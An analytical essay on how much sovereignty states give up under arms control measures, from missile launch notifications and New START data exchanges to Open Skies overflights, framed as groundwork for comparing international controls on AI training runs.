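# From notification to prior approval: what arms control measures cost states in sovereignty, and where AI measures fall

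## What sovereignty costs are and how measures are ranked by them

Arms control agreements limit the weapons states build, test, hold or use, and they usually also impose procedural duties, such as announcing tests, exchanging figures on missiles or admitting inspectors. Scholars of international law and politics call what a state gives up under such agreements a sovereignty cost. Some duties take away much more of a state's authority than others. Under a 1988 agreement, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union each undertook to notify the other at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, but neither needed the other's consent to launch. If a treaty instead forbade every launch until an international council had voted to allow it, the state would hand over much the same information (the date, the launch area and the area of impact),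 but the council would decide whether the launch went ahead.

The same contrast arises with artificial intelligence, because proposals for international control of AI borrow measures from arms control. These proposals often concern the training run, the computation that produces an AI model from data. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the run. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. Licensing is a form of prior approval in which a regulator must permit a training run, a model or a developer before the work may lawfully proceed. A duty to report compute and a duty to obtain a licence can apply to the same training run and require much the same paperwork, but only the licence requirement lets a regulator stop the run.

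### The definition

In *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (2007), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway traced the phrase "sovereignty costs" to a 1994 article on cooperation between states, apparently its earliest use. She also quoted a 2000 definition by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in which these costs range from "simple differences in outcome on particular issues", through a loss of authority over decisions in a whole field, to deeper encroachments on the state.

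Hathaway thought the lower end of this range too broad because, read literally, it counts any event that changes an outcome as a sovereignty cost. She preferred to count only reductions in a state's autonomy, and concluded that an agreement which gives no authority to an international institution probably imposes little or no sovereignty cost. On that view, the 1988 launch agreement would impose almost none. Yet it bars both parties from launching without warning, an option that military planners may value. A workable definition for arms control, between these two, is that a sovereignty cost is the authority over its own decisions that a state loses by accepting an international commitment. Under this definition, a notification duty has a small but nonzero sovereignty cost.

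Curtis Bradley, a lawyer, and Judith Kelley, a political scientist, raised a different objection to the term "sovereignty costs". In *The Concept of International Delegation* (2008), they pointed out that making binding agreements is one of the things sovereign states do, so a state that signs away some authority is also exercising its sovereignty. They wrote of lost autonomy instead, and distinguished it from other burdens of cooperation: accepting a policy that is not the state's first choice, facing worse consequences for breaking a promise, and spending money and staff on an organisation. A treaty can impose all these burdens and still leave the state free to make its own decisions.

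Losses of sovereignty matter most in security. Bradley and Kelley, citing Abbott and Snidal, wrote that sovereignty costs are highest when an issue touches a state's territory or its relations with its citizens. They added that delegations on security are "particularly costly because they relate to the preservation of the state". Their example is letting foreign or international officials command national troops. Unlike a wrong decision on postal rules, which causes inconvenience, a wrong decision on weapons could leave a state unable to defend itself, perhaps with no later chance to correct the mistake.

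The same clause can also have very different sovereignty costs for two states. The Dominican Republic may in theory take on the same restrictions as Iran when it accepts oversight by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks civilian nuclear programmes. Bradley and Kelley observed that the real sovereignty cost is far greater for Iran, because the Dominican Republic had neither the means nor the wish to build nuclear weapons. Ranking measures by their legal form therefore shows how much authority a state hands over, but not how much the state will mind, which depends on what it would otherwise have done.

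### Obligation, precision and delegation

Measures differ partly in how law-like they are. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides this into three dimensions, each of which can vary from low to high independently of the others. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the state. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how far states have empowered third parties to implement and interpret the rules, settle disputes and, in some cases, add new rules.

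The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water binds its parties and is quite precise, but gives almost no authority to anyone else. Abbott and colleagues rated the US–Soviet arms control treaties the same way, as high on obligation and precision but low on delegation. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise, delegated little and explicitly created no legal obligation. In *Introduction*, an essay from the same journal issue, Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues noted that arms control agreements had been growing more precise and their implementing bureaucracies larger.

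Whether precise wording raises or lowers a treaty's sovereignty cost depends on who interprets the treaty. Where each state interprets its own duties, vague wording gives it discretion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, commits its parties to pursue disarmament negotiations "in good faith", and each of them can argue that it does. But where a treaty sets up a body to interpret the rules, vague wording gives that discretion to the body. The United States wanted to limit the authority of the planned International Criminal Court, so in 1998 it pressed for clear and specific definitions of every crime the court could try. The UN Security Council has wide authority partly because "threat to the peace", one of the grounds on which it can act, is so vague.

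A launch notification and a launch permit could be equally binding and precise. They differ in delegation, and rating delegation only as "low" or "high" is too coarse to capture that difference.

### What states hand over when they delegate

Bradley and Kelley define international delegation as two or more states authorising an international body to decide or act. Their definition excludes mere promises, however strict, which are commitments. Bradley and Kelley distinguish eight kinds of authority that a body may receive: making or amending binding law (legislative), settling disputes (adjudicative), writing detailed rules under an existing treaty (regulatory), monitoring and enforcing compliance, controlling what comes up for decision, researching and advising, carrying out agreed policies, and passing its authority on to someone else (redelegation).

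Monitoring authority ranges from collecting voluntary reports to carrying out mandatory inspections on a state's territory. Some monitoring bodies may only gather and circulate information, while others may also declare a state to be in breach. Regulatory authority is the power to write administrative rules that implement, interpret or fill gaps in what the states have already agreed. The power to permit an act that the treaty otherwise forbids falls under legislative authority, although in domestic politics people call licensing a form of regulation. Bradley and Kelley's model for this power is the Security Council's authority to approve the use of force, which makes otherwise illegal conduct legal. An international body that approved missile tests or training runs would hold the same kind of power.

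They expected states to lose the most autonomy when an international body can pass binding laws without each state's ratification, or when its court's rulings take direct effect in domestic law. Regulatory authority reduces autonomy less. Monitoring can also reduce it, particularly if inspectors enter the country. In every case, the loss grows with the legal effect of the body's decisions and with its independence from the member states. That independence depends partly on its voting rules, its funding and how easily a state can leave.

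*Delegation and pooling* (Hooghe and Marks 2014), which estimates the authority of 72 international organisations, distinguishes pooling from delegation. In pooling, the member states keep the decision among themselves but may surrender the national veto, so that a majority can bind the rest. Bradley and Kelley showed that even a state that keeps its veto gives up some sovereignty when it needs the body's consent, because the veto can block decisions but cannot secure approval. If every member of a launch council had a veto, each could block its rivals' tests and none could be sure of carrying out its own.

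### Secrecy, timing and the decision

Governments that object to an arms control measure on grounds of sovereignty may be concerned about any of three losses. They may lose secrecy because others learn what they hold or plan, control over timing because they must wait before they act, or the power to decide for themselves.

These losses can occur separately. A state that declares its missile numbers each year loses secrecy but can still build, move or test whatever the treaty does not limit. A state that must wait 60 days before an act everyone already knows about loses only time. If a publicly announced launch were put to a vote, the state would lose the decision but hardly any secrecy. In practice, prior approval tends to involve all three losses, since a state seeking it must describe its plan and then wait for the answer.

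The steps below run from the least authority surrendered to the most.

| Step | What the state must do | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell other states about a planned act, which goes ahead whether or not they answer | Surprise |
| Declaration | State at intervals what it holds or does, such as the numbers and locations of its missiles | Secrecy about holdings |
| Observation | Let others look for themselves, by overflight or inspection | Control over what others see |
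| Notice with a wait or condition | Announce the act, then hold off for a fixed time or until a condition is met | Timing |
| Prior approval | Refrain from the act until another state or an international body permits it | The decision |

The ranking reflects only how much authority a state gives up. A state with much to hide may fear inspections more than a vote it expects to win, so the ranking alone does not predict which measures governments will refuse.

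Five questions place a particular measure on this scale:

1. What must the state disclose?
2. Must it do so before or after it has made its decision?
3. Who can say no, and by what vote?
4. What happens if nobody answers?
5. How fast can the state leave?

The two launch rules from the beginning require nearly the same disclosure but differ on the next three questions. A state gives its 24-hour notice after it has decided to launch, but it applies for a permit while the decision is still open. Nobody can refuse a notification. How hard a permit is to get depends on the voting rule. A council that needs unanimity gives every member a veto, whereas the Conference of the Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority.

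Notification and prior approval also differ in what happens if no one acts. A state that only has to give notice can launch its missile if no one replies, while a state that needs a council's approval cannot launch until the council votes. World trade law shows how much such a default can matter. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a panel's ruling took effect only if there was a consensus to adopt it, so the losing state could block it. Since 1995, rulings of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body have taken effect unless there is a consensus against them, which the winning state can always prevent.

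Most arms control agreements repeat a clause from the 1963 test ban that lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Abbott and colleagues noted that the withdrawing state itself judges whether this has happened. The legal right can still be hard to use. Bradley and Kelley contrasted the United States' 2005 withdrawal from a free-standing protocol on consular disputes with the position of a country that wants to leave the euro, where membership is tied to much else.

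### Whether the costs are overstated

Several scholars think the debate exaggerates what states give up. Hathaway argued that critics of international law overlook that states choose to delegate, and often gain ends they could not have reached alone. Andrew Guzman, a law professor, and Jennifer Landsidle, then a lawyer at the US State Department, went further in *The Myth of International Delegation* (2008). They examined the cases that critics cite most often and found that states had almost never handed over important decisions. The notable exceptions were the European Union and the Security Council, which both grew out of unusual circumstances after the Second World War. In the other cases, the delegated authority was narrow or technical, or the states had kept ways around it.

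Two of Guzman and Landsidle's cases come from arms control. The Additional Protocol to the IAEA's safeguards agreements allows a majority of the agency's Board of Governors to amend the lists of activities and equipment that states must declare, without ratification by each state. They called this a non-trivial and desirable delegation, leaving aside a national security exception that they read into the arrangement. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one party demand an inspection of another, which must give the inspectors access to the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. They found this delegation real but limited, because the inspection can only check compliance with rules the state has already accepted, and the state may withdraw from the convention. They also reported that, as of May 2003, no party had requested such an inspection.

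The political scientist Barbara Koremenos reached what looks like the opposite result. In a sample of nearly one hundred agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, she found that almost half involve delegation of some kind, most commonly of dispute resolution. Much of the disagreement arises because she counted delegations, while Guzman and Landsidle weighed how significant they were. Guzman and Landsidle pointed out that none of the agreements in her sample gave third parties the power to make rules beyond those in the agreement. In seven, the member states could make such rules, perhaps only by unanimity.

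Guzman and Landsidle's evidence gives good reason to doubt that international bodies already run national policy. It is a much weaker guide to the sovereignty costs of prior approval over weapons or AI, because they examined only delegations that states had been willing to accept. Their survey of working institutions leaves out demanding schemes that failed, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. They also relied heavily on the right to withdraw, which protects a state less well when it needs permission for something urgent, since the notice period may be longer than the state can wait. They ended by asking why states have been so protective of their sovereignty when problems such as war and nuclear proliferation call for collective decisions. That protectiveness is at least as consistent with high sovereignty costs as with low ones.

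## Launch notifications and data exchanges

Under the 1988 launch agreement, the United States must notify Russia no later than the day before it tests an intercontinental ballistic missile, such as one fired from the Californian coast towards Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The short message gives the date, the launch area and the area where the missile's re-entry vehicles (the parts that carry warheads) will come down. Russia must do the same before its own tests, and several other states have since made similar arrangements.

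A data exchange discloses far more than a launch notification. Under New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations, and kept the list up to date. Russia stopped supplying this data in 2023 but said it would keep announcing its launches. That choice is some of the best evidence available on how much more sovereignty a state gives up in a data exchange than in a launch notification.

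### A notice under the 1988 agreement

The 1988 agreement has six short articles and applies to launches in any direction (Federation of American Scientists, *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles*, 1988). Notifications travel between Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. In September 1987, the two governments had agreed to set up these centres, in a text that the United States circulated with the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 8 March 1988* (1988). Translators and technical experts staff them, according to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study of launch notices for the Pacific Forum.

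The sender has some control over how much it reveals. It chooses the size of the impact area, which it gives as either a set of boundary points or a circle with a centre and radius. For a launch from land, it must name the launch area. For a launch from a submarine, it need only name a sea or bay, or one quadrant of an ocean, so the notice does not reveal the submarine's position. The agreement does not require the sender to state the hour of launch, the type of missile or the purpose of the test.

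A notice stays valid for four days from the planned launch date. The United States need not send anything further if it cancels a test or delays it from Tuesday to Thursday.

None of the agreement's six articles provides for a reply, since the recipient has nothing to decide. Russia can only pass the details to the crews who watch for a missile attack. The two countries can hold consultations if both want them, but only on how the agreement is working and whether to amend it. Either country can leave by giving 12 months' written notice.

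The agreement also needs no inspectors, because compliance is easier to check from a distance than it is for most arms control duties. Both countries watch for missile launches with satellites and radars, so each can compare the launches it detects with the notices it has received and would immediately spot an unannounced one.

### Why the sender gains

A state that announces a missile test in advance gives up only a day's surprise, since the other side will see the launch anyway. In return, the other side is less likely to mistake the test for an attack. Early-warning crews have minutes to judge what they are seeing, and if they judge wrongly, the launching country faces retaliation. In TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko said that notice lets warning systems assess a launch beforehand and simply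 track it.

In a 1995 false alarm, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine. By most accounts, Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch, but the message never reached the radar crews. The incident supports both giving notice of launches and sending it through a fixed channel to people who know what to do with it.

Russia has even given notice of an attack. In November 2024, it told the United States before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The United States was arming Ukraine and had good reason to oppose the strike, but the notice gave it no power to stop the launch. Russia had a strong interest in keeping American crews from mistaking the missile for the start of a nuclear war.

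Launch notifications can still put the sender at a disadvantage by helping a rival gather intelligence on its missiles. A satellite can detect the heat of a rocket engine without advance notice, but the ships and aircraft that record a missile's radio signals and re-entry must be in position before the launch. A day's warning helps the rival position them. How much this matters depends on how much the sender has to hide about its missiles, and on how well the rival could have predicted the test without being told.

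### How the practice spread

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to notify each other of some launches. Their agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war required advance notice of a launch only if it would go beyond the launching country's territory toward the other party. It also required immediate notice of an accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. France and Britain signed similar accident agreements with the Soviet Union in 1976 and 1977, but these did not require them to announce launches.

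Attempts to widen the duty to notify then stalled for years because they were tied to larger treaties. SALT II, a 1979 treaty on strategic arms, contained a somewhat broader notification rule, but President Carter withdrew it from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1982 President Reagan proposed notice of all long-range and intermediate-range test launches, whatever their direction. Alberque and colleagues report that Soviet negotiators refused to discuss such measures outside a full arms treaty.

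By the spring of 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union had put very similar notification clauses into the draft of START, the treaty to cut their strategic arsenals. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), the United States suggested in mid-May that they take the clause out and agree on it separately. They signed the separate agreement on 31 May, but did not sign START until 1991. Launch notices therefore had their own legal basis, which helped them outlast the data exchange 35 years later.

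Other states adapted the model to their own rivalries.

| Arrangement | Launches covered | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, 1971 | Launches beyond national territory towards the other party | Advance notice, no fixed period |
| US–Soviet, 1988 | All intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 24 hours |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles | Advance notice, no fixed period |
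| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles, with exceptions | 72 hours before a five-day launch window |
| Russia–China, 2009 | Ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 km fired in listed directions, and space launches | 24 hours |

A short agreement between India and Pakistan requires each to notify the other of missile tests and sets modest limits on the tests themselves. A test missile may not cross their border or the Line of Control in Kashmir, fly within 40 km of either, or land within 75 km of either, and neither country may put a test launch site within 40 km of them. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles or most launches from submarines. Each side has complained that the other failed to announce tests, and Alberque and colleagues, drawing on interviews with officials in both capitals, call compliance spotty.

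The gap for cruise missiles mattered in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace before it crashed. India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the launch only about 48 hours later, at a press conference. India could not have given advance notice of an accident, but a broader duty to report incidents at once might have helped. Some Pakistani leaders still believe that India fired the missile on purpose.

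Russia sought its agreement with China because most intercontinental missiles that China tests fly north or north-east, towards Russian territory. The agreement therefore requires China to announce launches to the west, north-west, north and north-east, and Russia to announce those to the east, north-east, south and south-east. Each side must also send a second message within 48 hours after the launch. But the two governments kept some secrecy. Each could skip the advance notice for one launch in the first five years, and can now skip it for two a year. They have extended the agreement until December 2030.

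This right to skip a few notices addresses the fear that a notice will help the other side spy on a test, because a state can keep its most sensitive launches to itself and still announce the rest. It also removes some of the protection that notice provides, since an unannounced launch may now be either a permitted exception or something worse.

South Korea accepted a one-sided duty under missile guidelines that it renegotiated with the United States in 2001. It had to tell Washington in advance about every test launch, including the name of the system and the number of the test in its series. The same guidelines limited the range of its missiles. The two governments lifted the restrictions in 2021, and it is not publicly known whether South Korea still sends the notices. A notification duty can limit a state's sovereignty more when only one side owes it, and when the recipient also sets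 the limits that the tests must respect.

### The Hague Code and its gaps

The Hague Code of Conduct, a politically binding code from 2002, was an attempt to make launch notices a worldwide practice. Subscribing states promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, giving the general class of vehicle, the planned launch window, the launch area and the direction. They also promise a light form of declaration, a yearly statement on their missile and space launch policies that includes the number and class of launches in the previous year.

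Alberque and colleagues give the number of subscribing states as 145 in one passage and 154 in another. Either figure overstates the code's success, because many subscribers have no long-range missiles and so no launches to announce. India has joined, but China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Israel, Egypt and Syria have not.

The largest missile powers were slow to comply. The United States withheld its notices at first because it wanted a separate system with Russia to come into operation. Russia began sending notices under the code in 2004 but stopped in 2008. One of its complaints was that the United States was not complying. The United States began sending notices in June 2010, hoping that Russia would resume. Subscribing states share the notices only with each other, so outsiders cannot tell how well either country has complied since.

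Russia had pushed for a much more demanding scheme, the Global Control System. It would have covered every missile with a range above 500 km, offered security assurances to members in good standing and set up an international centre to detect launches and check the notices. Governments adopted the simpler code instead. Alberque and colleagues attribute this to the Russian plan's complexity, the bitter dispute over missile defence and the slim chance of agreement on either the assurances or the centre.

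### China's reluctance

China has declined to join the Hague Code and avoided negotiating a launch agreement with the United States. Its officials say that established missile powers wrote the code to suit themselves, that it neglects developing countries with space programmes, and that the United Nations is the proper forum.

Alberque and colleagues suggest several further motives. Notices might help the United States time its intelligence-gathering, and would draw attention to how often China tests (in 2021 it tested more ballistic missiles than the rest of the world combined). China's deterrent relies on concealment and on missiles that move by road, so its testing patterns may be more useful to a rival than American or Russian ones. Chinese officials also worry that a safer relationship would encourage the United States to take more risks in East Asia. On this last view, some danger of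 misunderstanding keeps the United States cautious, so China would lose leverage as well as secrecy under a measure that reduced the danger.

Yet China already discloses part of what a launch notice would contain. Like other states, it issues warnings that tell aircraft and ships to avoid a hazardous area for a set time, but states need not disclose that a missile is the reason. In September 2024, according to press reports, China also directly notified the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand before its first intercontinental missile test over the Pacific since 1980.

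Alberque and colleagues think China might be persuaded that a formal agreement would differ little in practice from what it does now. They are probably right about the information China would share, but a binding agreement would end its freedom to decide case by case whom to tell, or to say nothing about the next test. A state that values this freedom gives up real sovereignty when it accepts even the lightest arms control duty. The Russia–China agreement shows that Beijing will do so when a neighbour presses for years and the terms leave room for exceptions.

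Geography also partly explains which states have agreed to notify each other of missile tests. China and India notify each other of military flights near their disputed frontier but have no agreement on missile tests, and neither has usually tested in the other's direction. Russia and China made such an agreement, as did India and Pakistan, and in both cases tests flew towards the other party or close to its border. As missiles gain range, the direction of a test becomes a poorer guide to where the missile could land, so this reason for not notifying becomes weaker.

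### The joint data centre that never opened

The United States and Russia also tried to share data from their warning systems. In September 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to give each other continuous information on launches that their satellites and radars detected. A memorandum of June 2000 provided for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work together around the clock, with 62 more Russians in support.

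The centre was to cover launches of US and Russian intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles first, then add shorter-range missiles and more launches by other countries. In December 2000 the two governments signed a companion memorandum on notifications before and after launches. It covered space rockets and any ballistic missile that travelled more than 500 km and rose higher than 500 km.

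The centre never opened. Talks on implementing the plans stalled in 2001, when the new Bush administration prioritised missile defence over them, and also ran into trouble over funding, taxes and legal liability. Russia refused to carry out the companion memorandum while the United States and NATO pressed ahead with missile defences in Europe. Negotiators tried again under President Obama but made no substantial progress, and the two sides gave up after Russia violated a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

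Sharing sensor data reveals more than sending notices, because it can show a rival what one's satellites and radars miss. The centre might therefore have intruded more on sovereignty, but the record does not show that it failed for this reason. Both governments had signed, and their known disputes were about missile defence, money and legal terms. The failure is better evidence that such a centre is easy to delay. It needs premises, staff, a budget and rules on who pays when something goes wrong, and a reluctant government can stall over each of these. The 1988 notices could begin as soon as the agreement on them was signed, because the offices to send them already existed.

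### New START's data exchange

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. To make those limits meaningful, each government had to tell the other what it had, in three stages.

1. Soon after the treaty took effect in February 2011, the two sides filled a shared database. Each listed its missiles, launchers and heavy bombers by number, type and location, along with the bases and other facilities that housed them. Every missile and heavy bomber had its own identifying number.
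2. Every six months each side supplied a fresh set of figures.
3. Between these updates each side notified the other of changes, generally within days. When a missile left its base for a repair depot, for instance, or a bomber went out of service, a message recorded the change.

These messages went through the same risk reduction centres as launch notices. By the time Russia suspended its participation, the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 of them, or five to six a day over 12 years.

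A single movement message could intrude less on a state's sovereignty than a launch notice, because it often came after the event and so gave no advance warning. The messages intruded more as they accumulated, because a country with the database and all the later messages could follow a rival's individual missiles from factory to base to depot, and could see how the rival maintained and replaced its forces. Inspectors could then check a sample of the entries on site. Still, neither country needed the other's consent to move a missile or replace one within the treaty's limits.

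The 1991 START treaty had gone further by giving each side access to telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits in flight, including its speed, acceleration and guidance behaviour. Each party had to disclose the radio frequencies it used and, with few exceptions, could not encrypt the signal. These rules lapsed in December 2009. Telemetry is more revealing than notice of an upcoming test because it helps a rival work out how well the missile performs.

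In return for this loss of secrecy, both governments could plan against known forces instead of guesses. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, said in WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, an ABC News report, that the treaty's "whole value" was predictability. She said US intelligence could tell without Russian help whether Russia was keeping its promises. If so, Russian data was more a convenience than a necessity for Washington, at least for the main limits. Such data would have been more valuable to a state with fewer satellites.

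### What Russia dropped in 2023 and what it kept

In February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia could not allow Americans to inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had never resumed, so the immediate practical loss was the data exchanged under the treaty.

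The United States responded in kind, and from 1 June 2023 it stopped telling Russia the status and location of US missiles and launchers. Both governments still said they would keep to the 1988 agreement. China Daily quoted Russian deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov as saying that Moscow would go on announcing launches to avoid dangerous escalation, and that Washington had declared the same intention.

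The episode is close to a controlled comparison because the same two governments, openly hostile and with the same missiles, stopped the declarations but kept the notices. This fits the ranking of measures by how much sovereignty states give up, which places declarations above notices because they reveal more.

Some of the difference, however, may arise because the notices rested on a separate agreement with no expiry date, so Russia could suspend New START without touching them. To end that 1988 agreement, Russia would have had to make a separate decision and give a year's notice. Putin's stated objections also concerned inspections and, as TASS reported, how to count the British and French arsenals. He did not single out the data exchange. The notices also protected Russia whenever it tested a missile, which a list of bases did not do in the same way. Notices impose little on the sender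 and benefit it directly. Both are reasons to keep them, and we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

Russia also promised to respect New START's limits on warheads and launchers until the treaty expired. This third choice complicates the ranking, because limits on deployment look like a heavier burden than filling in a database. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if Washington did the same. According to Politico's *Trump won’t extend nuclear arms treaty with Russia, wants a new one* (2026), the plan would have left out inspectors. Russia was readier to accept a ceiling on its forces than to let Americans check them. One possible reason is that Russia could abandon a voluntary ceiling whenever it chose but could not take back information it had handed over.

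### After the treaty expired

New START ended on 5 February 2026. President Trump had called Putin's offer a good idea but did not formally answer it, and after the treaty expired he asked for a new one instead. In their arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When a reporter asked whether the two countries had agreed to keep to the old terms, White House spokeswoman Karoline Leavitt replied "Not to my knowledge" (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). Russia had already said it no longer considered itself bound by the warhead limit.

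No treaty now requires the database, the twice-yearly updates or the movement messages. The 1988 agreement does not depend on New START and remains in force, as does a 1989 agreement on announcing major strategic exercises. The US State Department had said so in April 2025. Because the messages are confidential, it is harder to establish whether both sides still send every notice. Alberque and colleagues infer that they do, since neither has accused the other of stopping. The lack of accusations is reasonable evidence, because each country would detect a launch that the other had failed to announce, but it does not confirm that every notice is sent.

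News reports that no nuclear arms control treaty remains between the United States and Russia are correct about limits on weapons, but they can easily obscure the fact that the two governments must still notify each other of launches. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) included such a statement in late September, when the Kremlin complained that negotiations on a successor treaty had not begun. The Kremlin's spokesman expected the negotiations to be long and meticulous. Until they succeed, these notices are among the few regular exchanges about nuclear forces that the two governments still owe each other.

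The leaders of the United States, China and Russia held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. One of the four points in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) concerns nuclear weapons. In it the leaders promise only a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They do not mention launch notices, data exchanges or New START. They repeat that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The preamble of the 1988 agreement contains the same sentence, but that agreement also imposed a specific duty with a 24-hour deadline.

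China's President Xi called at the summit for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms among the three powers. According to the Global Times (2026), American and Chinese defence officials had also met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication and avoiding miscalculation. The published accounts of both meetings do not mention missile launches. Alberque and colleagues had urged in May that talks building on China's 2024 notice be a top priority for meetings between Xi and Trump. They thought a three-way launch agreement had almost no chance, because Russia insists that Britain and France join any nuclear talks involving more than two countries. A US–Chinese agreement would avoid that obstacle. It could be discussed in the promised dialogue, but no government has yet announced that it will be.

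## Overflights and inspections

A government that sends a launch notice or fills in a missile database controls what it tells the other side. If it leaves out a missile, the other side has to detect the omission from afar. Overflights and inspections end that control because foreigners gather the facts themselves. The host government gives up a say over who may enter its airspace and buildings, when they may come, and what they may look at.

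### An Open Skies flight, step by step

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) lets its members in North America, Europe and the former Soviet Union fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory. It came into force in 2002, and members have since carried out more than 1,500 flights.

Each member has a passive quota, which is the number of flights it must accept in a year. The United States had to accept 42, as did Russia and Belarus jointly. The annex reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists lists 12 each for Turkey and Ukraine and two for Portugal. No member may fly more missions over others than it must accept, and no single observer may use more than half of a host's quota. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Spain accepts four flights, so any one country can make at most two of them.

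Members of the Open Skies Treaty divide up the flights each year by consensus. If they cannot agree on a country's share within three weeks, it keeps the previous year's allocation. This rule should prevent any country from avoiding flights by blocking the talks, but a dispute between Russia and Georgia stopped almost all flights in 2018.

The observing state then gives at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival. It names the crew, the aircraft, the point of entry and the approximate distance it wants to fly, but not the route. The host must acknowledge the message within 24 hours and may not refuse the visit at this stage. The host may insist on supplying the aircraft, but must then fit it with the full set of agreed sensors.

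The observing team hands over its mission plan, which contains the route, only after reaching the airfield, and takes off at least 24 hours later. The host therefore has three days' notice of the team's arrival and at least one day's notice of its route. In that time it can move a missile launcher into a shed, though it can hardly hide an airfield. The route may pass over any point in the country, including airspace that the host closes to other traffic as dangerous. The aircraft may not circle over one spot or cross its own path, and it must stay ten kilometres from the border of any state outside the treaty. The team must finish the flight within 96 hours of arrival.

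The host has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, and it may do so on three grounds:

- the weather makes the flight unsafe
- an airfield that the flight needs is out of use
- the plan breaks the treaty's own rules, for example on distance or height

No change to the flight plan may put any part of the host's territory out of view. If the two sides still disagree eight hours after the team submitted its plan, the observers may cancel the flight without it counting against their quota. The host may forbid a flight only if it violates the treaty or the team arrives more than 24 hours late. The host must state its reasons at once and send every treaty member a written explanation within a week.

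The host's monitors fly on board, and one sits at each sensor console if the aircraft belongs to the observing side. The treaty permits ordinary cameras, video, infrared scanners and radar, all of types that any member can buy. It limits cameras to a ground resolution of 30 centimetres, so two objects closer together than that blur into one. The limit is 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and three metres for radar. The crew may not record radio signals or transmit pictures from the air. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, commercial satellites take sharper images than the treaty allows, with a resolution of 25 centimetres.

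After landing, the two sides seal the film together. The host receives a copy, and any other member may request one. A small country without satellites can therefore get pictures of a neighbour's bases, and the neighbour knows they are genuine because its own officers watched the crew take them.

### From Eisenhower's proposal to the withdrawals

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and open their skies to each other's reconnaissance aircraft. Soviet leaders refused, and Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as a scheme for spying.

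The exchange would have been less equal than it sounded. Foreigners could already learn a good deal about American bases from newspapers and maps, while the Soviet Union kept even basic facts about its forces secret. Neither country had spy satellites, so secrecy about the location of Soviet bombers and factories protected them from attack. Soviet leaders would have traded that secrecy for information they already partly had.

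By 1992, satellites had been photographing both countries for three decades, and the Soviet Union had collapsed. The new treaty also contained safeguards missing from Eisenhower's outline, such as the quotas, the monitors on board and the cap on resolution. Friendlier politics no doubt helped, but Russia had less to lose because a camera limited to a resolution of 30 centimetres could show Washington little about Russian bases that satellites did not already show.

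A member can leave the treaty on six months' notice. Most arms control agreements require a departing party to claim that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but this one does not. The two largest members, the United States and Russia, still gave reasons when they left. The United States announced its withdrawal in May 2020 and left in November. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo accused Russia of several violations. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 km, closed a strip along the border of Georgia's two breakaway regions, and in 2019 refused a flight over a large military exercise. Pompeo also said that Russia appeared to be using its own flights to pick targets in the United States and Europe.

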